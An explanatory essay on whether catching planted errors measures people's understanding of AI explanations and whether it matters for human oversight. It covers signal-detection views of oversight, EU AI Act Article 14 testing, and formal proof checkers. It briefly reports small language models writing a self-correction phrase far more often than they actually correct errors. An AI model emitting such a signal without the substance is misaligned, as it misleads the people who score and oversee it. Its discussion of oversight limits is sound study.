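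Readers can miss a contradiction even when they remember the information they need to catch it. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) asked 180 adults to judge whether each sentence of a story was consistent with everything before it. In one story, two men watch a card game in a park, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Participants caught 57% of such contradictions. But when a final test asked what the men had been playing, about 70% correctly chose only the card game. So in at least 13% of cases, people missed the contradiction and later picked the right game, though a few may have guessed.

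In an earlier study with the same kind of story, Singer and colleagues found that readers slowed down at contradictory sentences, but people asked to judge every sentence missed nearly half of the contradictions. A reader may therefore register a contradiction without becoming aware of it.

### What a catch shows

Some planted errors take very little understanding to catch. A child who hasn't followed the rest of the story can still tell that a home run doesn't belong in a church. A reader who objects to everything will also catch the planted errors, without understanding the text.

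A reader may also notice that something is wrong without being able to correct it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found a similar but extreme gap in small language models, which they had trained to write "Ah! I made a mistake" after a faulty step and then correct it. When one of these models continued multiplications in which a similar model had gone wrong, it wrote the phrase 78% of the time but gave the right correction only 40% of the time. Scoring only the phrase would have made the model seem much better at multiplication than it was.

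People can often catch an error because they knew the answer before they read the explanation. The pupils who judged a robot's sums did far better when they had solved the problem themselves. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 adults to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced its suggestion.

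Participants first classified some biographies without the AI, which allowed the researchers to measure how difficult each one was:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five options. The difficulty is 0.25 if 80% of people agree and 0.5 if 60% agree. Zhang and colleagues called biographies below 0.25 easy and those above 0.5 hard.

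On easy biographies, people who saw the highlighted words accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who didn't. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlighting may have made people slightly more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. This pattern was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118).

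Someone who rejected a wrong suggestion had probably worked out the profession from the biography, so the rejection alone doesn't show that they understood how the AI worked. The highlighted words still seem to have helped on the easy cases, because the other group had the same biographies and rejected fewer wrong suggestions.

The paper's title goes too far as a general rule, because people can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that says a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Anyone can follow the path and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, they have caught an error, though the maze might still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, one highlighted path is little help, because the viewer also needs to see the shortest paths to the other two.

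Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve people's decisions only as far as they make answers easier to verify. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations produced no clear benefit of this kind. However, knowing how each study turned out could have influenced Fok and Weld's judgments about which explanations allowed verification.

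Checking a maze path requires no knowledge of how the AI found it. Fok and Weld accept this, and argue that for a single decision it hardly matters whether an explanation describes the AI's real process. But it matters a good deal when interpreting a caught error, because someone who understands mazes can notice that the path crosses a wall without understanding anything about the AI.

Catching an error can even leave a reader worse off, because a right answer can come with a wrong explanation. Suppose the assistant had priced the jacket at $66 by taking 7.5% of $80 as the tax. The method is wrong, but it gives the correct tax of $6. A shopper who spotted the mistake and rejected the $66 because of it would have rejected the right price.

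### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Even a well-scored test may reveal little about how people handle the errors that AI systems make on their own, partly because editing an explanation can leave inconsistencies. If an experimenter changes the tax in step 3 from $6 to $8 but leaves the total at $66, a reader can catch the error by adding $60 and $8, so the test measures addition rather than knowledge of tax. To avoid this, the experimenter has to change the total to $68 as well.

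Experimenters can also plant only the errors that they think of or that their models generate. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared mathematical errors made by language models with those made by people. The models' errors were less varied and fell into tighter groups of recurring types. A test built from model-written errors could therefore be too narrow for judging how well someone checks a student's work. This may be less of a problem for AI explanations, since their natural errors also come from models.

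The right mixture of errors depends on the task. Omissions were the most common error in Park and colleagues' moral explanations. But *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) examined models' predictions of what computer programs would do and sorted the errors into nine types. Mistakes in computation were the most common, and skipped statements were a separate, less common type. A test with equal numbers of each error would misrepresent the errors in both tasks.

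Results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, even when the types match. Wu and colleagues based their planted errors on errors that models naturally made in multiplication. For one model, the planting program could reproduce 99 of 100 natural errors exactly. After training on planted errors, that model recognized 83% of the planted errors in a test but only 20% of the natural ones.

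Wu and colleagues think the difference is that natural errors depend on context. Their program put errors in random places, whereas a model makes errors where the problem is likely to mislead it. Their models were checking the work of near copies of themselves, so they probably shared the weaknesses that caused the errors. People may share fewer of those weaknesses, but they probably share some. For example, the original price in step 3 could mislead a shopper as easily as a chatbot.

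### Building a better test item

Researchers can deal with most of these problems through the design of the test:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The reader objects to everything | Give other readers a sound version that is otherwise identical. Frick and Schüler changed only one word. |
| The reader didn't need the explanation | Show another group the answer without it, as Zhang and colleagues did. |
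| The reader may or may not have known the key fact | Test that fact separately, as Speckmann and Unkelbach did. |
| The reader objects for the wrong reason | Ask which step is wrong and what it should say. |
| The reader notices but says nothing | Record reading times, then ask directly. |
| The "error" makes sense on another reading | Have people who know the subject try to make it true. |
| The error isn't like real ones | Start with errors from real AI outputs. |

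Researchers could build a test item about the jacket by collecting chatbot answers to shopping problems until they found one that taxed the original price. They would keep that answer as the flawed version and make a correct version by changing the tax to 10% of $60 and the total to $66.

They would then look for ways the flawed version could be true. Even familiar test items can fail this check. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* gives the example of Mary, a strict vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger, but a reader could suppose the cheeseburger is for a friend. The jacket problem can fail because some US states tax the full price when a manufacturer's coupon pays for the discount, so the item should say that the store is giving the discount.

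Both versions should also begin with an added sentence, "Sales tax applies to the price after the discount." This makes the text slightly less natural and turns the error into a contradiction, but otherwise only readers who already knew the rule could catch the error. A shopper who didn't know the rule can learn it from the added sentence and use it to reject step 3.

About a week beforehand, the researchers would include a tax question among other arithmetic problems to find out who knew the rule. One group would then read the flawed explanation, another the correct one, and a third only the answer. Everyone would have a box for comments. Participants would then calculate the price of a $200 coat with a 30% discount and 5% sales tax. The right answer is $147, but someone who copies the method in step 3 will get $150. The researchers would wait until after this problem to ask whether anything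 was wrong with the explanation and how to fix it.

| Knew the rule beforehand | Response to step 3 | Price of the coat | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Corrects the tax to $6 | $147 | Learned the rule from the explanation and applied it |
| Yes | Corrects the tax to $6 | $147 | Checked the step, perhaps using what they already knew |
| Yes | No objection | $147 | Understands the tax, but overlooked the error or silently corrected it |
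| No | Objects but can't correct it | $150 | Sensed a problem without understanding it |
| No | No objection | $150 | Learned the wrong method |

*Possible results for readers of the flawed version.*

An ordinary test would count the third and last shoppers as the same kind of miss, although only the third can price a coat. Reading times could help explain the third pattern. If shoppers who knew the rule and didn't object spent longer on step 3 than similar shoppers did on the version without the error, some of them probably registered the problem. But the extra time wouldn't show whether they had consciously corrected the tax or just hesitated and read on.

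## Is error detection the measure of understanding that matters most for safety?

In the jacket test, a teacher would look mainly at who can price the coat. Someone responsible for a hospital's dosing software would look mainly at who objects, because a clinician who understands that a dose is wrong but lets it pass hasn't protected the patient. On that view, researchers who care about safety should judge an explanation by whether it helps people catch errors. The argument has three steps:

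1. Oversight of an AI system prevents harm only if someone notices when the system is wrong.
2. People can like an explanation, trust the system and remember what they read, and still fail to notice.
3. A safety test of understanding should therefore measure whether people notice.

In experiments by Glenberg and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, missing an error hardly lowered people's confidence or trust, which supports the middle step of the argument. The conclusion is harder to support if it means that detection matters most. An error has to be detected before anyone can correct it, but oversight also needs other things, and in some fields software can find errors without a person noticing them first.

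### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial for oversight to reduce risk. They treat the overseer as a signal detector and ask how the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and criterion.

Their account counts unfair outputs as errors, along with inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to score because someone has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, but treats men and women with the same qualifications alike. An overseer who wants equal selection rates would flag the shortlist, while one who wants equal treatment of equal qualifications would not. The experimenters' choice of standard determines whether the flag counts as a hit or a false alarm.

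Error detection can be crucial for safety without being the best measure of understanding. A person can detect errors reliably while understanding little about the system, as the English pupils did by comparing the robot's sums with their own.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to:

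- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

So the law requires detection, but alongside understanding and the ability to act. It sets no minimum hit rate.

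Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each reviewer catches 70% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair catches 91% of false matches and wrongly rejects 19% of true ones.

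None of these duties applies yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review, but an amendment postponed them six days before that date.

### How an inspector could test compliance

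*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company meets Article 14. In one, an inspector uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have been trained, have been told about automation bias, and have a stop button. This check is easy to carry out, but a clinician who satisfies the whole checklist could still miss every wrong dose.

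The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. This gives direct evidence, but it requires people with experience running such studies, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since the software or the staff may change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. They warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did its best.

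To score such a test, an inspector has to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. European airports already do something similar by adding false threats to luggage images.

Leaving oversight untested is also risky. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people are more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, even though there is limited evidence that the human reduces risk. A doctor who approves all of an AI's diagnoses may therefore make patients trust them more without improving them. Proponents of detection tests can fairly say that the checklist would not reveal this.

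### Noticing without the power to act

An overseer who spots a wrong dose can't help if nobody will listen. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight requires four things:

- Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives them none.
- Epistemic access means that they know enough about the risk and about what would reduce it.
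- Self-control means that they can choose an action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may find the job so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.
- Fitting intentions means that they want to reduce the risk.

Detection is part of epistemic access, which also includes knowing what to do about the error. A rough formula shows why the rest matters:

share of harmful errors prevented = H × a × e

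The share of harm an overseer prevents is the hit rate multiplied by the share of noticed errors that the overseer acts on and the share of those actions that work. If every action works, an overseer who notices 90% of errors but acts on only 30% of those prevents 27% of the harm. A colleague who notices 60% and acts on 90% of those prevents 54%. A hospital that chose between them by hit rate would choose the one who prevents less harm.

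People sometimes notice problems but fail to act on them. Some of the Tanzanian pupils gave up right answers after noticing that the robot was wrong, and data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study leaned toward deploying a model that had made them suspicious. Organizations can also withhold the power to act. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so detecting every error would not have been enough.

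Supporters of the signal detection approach accept this. Langer and Baum contributed to the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which followed a seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. The framework describes monitoring as signal detection, then adds two conditions for intervening. Overseers need the capability to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and intervening must be feasible in the time available and at an acceptable cost. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring system, they found that two people officially shared the oversight and each might leave a problem to the other.

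Tests should measure detection and action together, as Langer, Lazar and Baum propose, by giving overseers a working override and recording which errors get through. Such a test may still overstate how often people act in real work, because stopping a test system is unlikely to anger a manager. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

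### Predicting where a system will fail

Error detection comes too late for some decisions. A hospital has to decide whether to use dosing software for children before it has seen the software's doses for them. In other cases, there is an output but no time to check it. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver who knew about that weakness might have taken over in advance, while one who waited to notice the mistake would have had little time to brake.

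Understanding a system's "capacities and limitations", the phrase used in Article 14, includes being able to predict what the system will do in new situations, so a safety test should arguably ask people to make such predictions.

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues count against using prediction alone, because the people who best predicted the model's prices were worse at correcting its mistake. But they had not predicted whether a price would be wrong. A fairer test would show people new cases and ask which ones the system will get wrong. Researchers could score the answers with d', counting each correctly predicted failure as a hit. Planted bugs suit this test because researchers know what the model relies on. Someone who has learned that a model recognizes wolves by the snow should predict that it will call a husky on snow a wolf.

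In this form, prediction and detection are similar, since both require people to separate the cases a system gets wrong from those it gets right. But prediction helps people decide where to use a system, whereas only detection can catch a failure that nobody expected.

### Faults that nobody planted

Experimenters can plant only the faults they have thought of, so a high score on a planted-error test shows little about whether people would notice other faults. Langer, Lazar and Baum raise a similar doubt about fairness software, asking whether a tool is successful if it detects only one kind of unfairness.

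Some faults also don't show up in any single output. Suppose a bank's AI approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 50% from another, although their financial records are equally good. Each refusal may look reasonable, so a loan officer who checks explanations one at a time could have excellent sensitivity and never see the problem. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which means checking individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns over days or weeks. Asking people to find an error in step 3 of an explanation tests only real-time oversight.

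Proponents can reply that any test samples cases, including a prediction test, which covers only the situations someone chose to include. A low score is still useful, because a clinician who misses obvious planted dosing errors will probably miss some real ones too. A high score is less informative, since it supports confidence only about faults like those in the test. Testers can widen the range of faults by taking errors from incident reports, and can test systemic oversight by planting a pattern across hundreds of decisions.

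### Objections that make things worse

An overseer can also do harm by rejecting correct outputs. In-Mind describes a hypothetical AI called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and is overseen by doctors who would get 80% right on their own. If the doctors replaced DocBot's diagnosis every time they disagreed with it, accuracy would fall to 80%.

Suppose the doctors are more selective. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. If every override of a wrong diagnosis corrects it and every override of a right one spoils it, the doctors help only if 100 × H is greater than 900 × F, which means that F must be less than a ninth of H. The more accurate the AI is, the harder this becomes:

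| AI's accuracy | Highest F at which overseers do no net harm | d' needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 2.8 |

*Calculated for overseers who catch 60% of the AI's errors.*

Overseers with a lower d' could still help by objecting only when they are very sure, but they would catch fewer errors. The calculation also assumes that a false alarm is as harmful as a miss. If an objection only prompts a second opinion, a false alarm may waste a few minutes.

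This objection applies less to Langer, Baum and Schlicker, whose approach already accounts for false alarms. Gaube and colleagues go further and treat error detection as the middle of three increasingly demanding goals. The easiest is handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The hardest is synergy, in which people override the AI when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, ideally doing better together than either would alone. Someone who catches many errors may still fall short of synergy.

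### Errors that software can exclude

All of these objections are compatible with the idea that a person has to notice the error. In a recent case from mathematics, nobody noticed an error.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of 17 million lines of source code for a program called Lean, with no paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 035*, and would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

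Lean checks formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, the part that does the checking, rejects any step that doesn't follow. Length and confident wording don't affect the kernel's checks, though they seem to make human readers miss errors.

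A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of existing mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

1. Lean's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the statement.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
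3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Understanding of the proof lagged far behind its verification. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate set of checks, which finished without errors, and posted a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of AI. The guide, a working draft, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and takes other parts from the Lean code. Rubinstein could therefore confirm that the theorem is true before being able to explain fully why.

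A reader would probably never find one faulty step planted in those 17 million lines, but the checkers would have rejected the proof. If the goal is to keep errors out, it doesn't seem to matter here whether people can detect them or understand the proof. The same could be true of some safety problems. If engineers prove that a pump's software can never deliver more than a set maximum dose, the proof protects patients whether or not the nurses can follow it. On this argument, money for helping people read explanations might do more good if it were spent on building checkers.

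### What is left for people to notice

The jacket example shows what a checker can't do. Someone could ask Lean to confirm either of these calculations:

0.75 × 80 + 0.10 × 80 = 68

1.10 × (0.75 × 80) = 66

Both statements are true, so Lean would accept a proof of either, but only the second describes how the tax works. If someone puts the mistake from step 3 into the statement itself, Lean will certify the wrong price, and a person has to notice that the statement doesn't match the question.

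Formal statements don't always match the claims they accompany. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that people need to test AI-written code before relying on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

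The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect because people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding that statement to Mathlib. Alpöge's code had to match a public statement that others had already examined.

People also have to make sure that the checker works. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean and a separate checker called nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it had exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which made the problem plain, and Lean's developers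 had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

Experts drew different lessons from this. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught such an error after the main one missed it. De Moura, who created Lean, replied in effect that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs to get through, but that users must keep both checkers up to date.

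The developers have since reduced the risk further. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a new checker with a proof of its own consistency. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it rules out programming mistakes in the checker. A bug could still exist in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so there is also a version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to share such a bug. Both versions accepted the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, so an AI also helped build one of the programs that checked the proof.

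A larger limit is that many questions have no such checker. Lean can't determine whether a patient has pneumonia, whether a moral argument has left something out, or which standard of fairness a hiring tool should meet. AI critics can comment on all of these, but they miss errors and report false ones. Even in mathematics, much work is still written in ordinary prose. Torres reports that soon after Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Readers still had to find the errors in it, though they had help from AI models and reported problems within hours.

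Proponents of error detection can concede that people don't need to check the steps of a formal proof and still defend testing whether people notice when the statement being proved is wrong. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can read it carefully. Researchers could pair plain-language claims with formal versions, alter the formal version in half the pairs, and see who notices the change.

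### What would count as evidence

If error detection matters as much as its proponents think, overseers who catch more planted errors should let fewer harmful mistakes through at work than others with similar authority and workloads. Proponents would have to reconsider if hospital or bank records showed no such link, or if people who were good at predicting a system's failures prevented more harm than people who were good at spotting them.

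Critics who stress the power to act could test their view in an organization that makes it easier for staff to override its AI. If harm falls sharply while detection scores stay the same, detection was not the main obstacle. If staff override more often but harm doesn't fall, because they still can't tell which outputs are wrong, these critics should give detection more weight.

The strongest evidence for automatic checking would be a field in which people stopped reviewing individual outputs and serious errors didn't increase. The strongest evidence against it would be a series of accidents in systems that had passed every check, because someone had proved the wrong thing and nobody had noticed.
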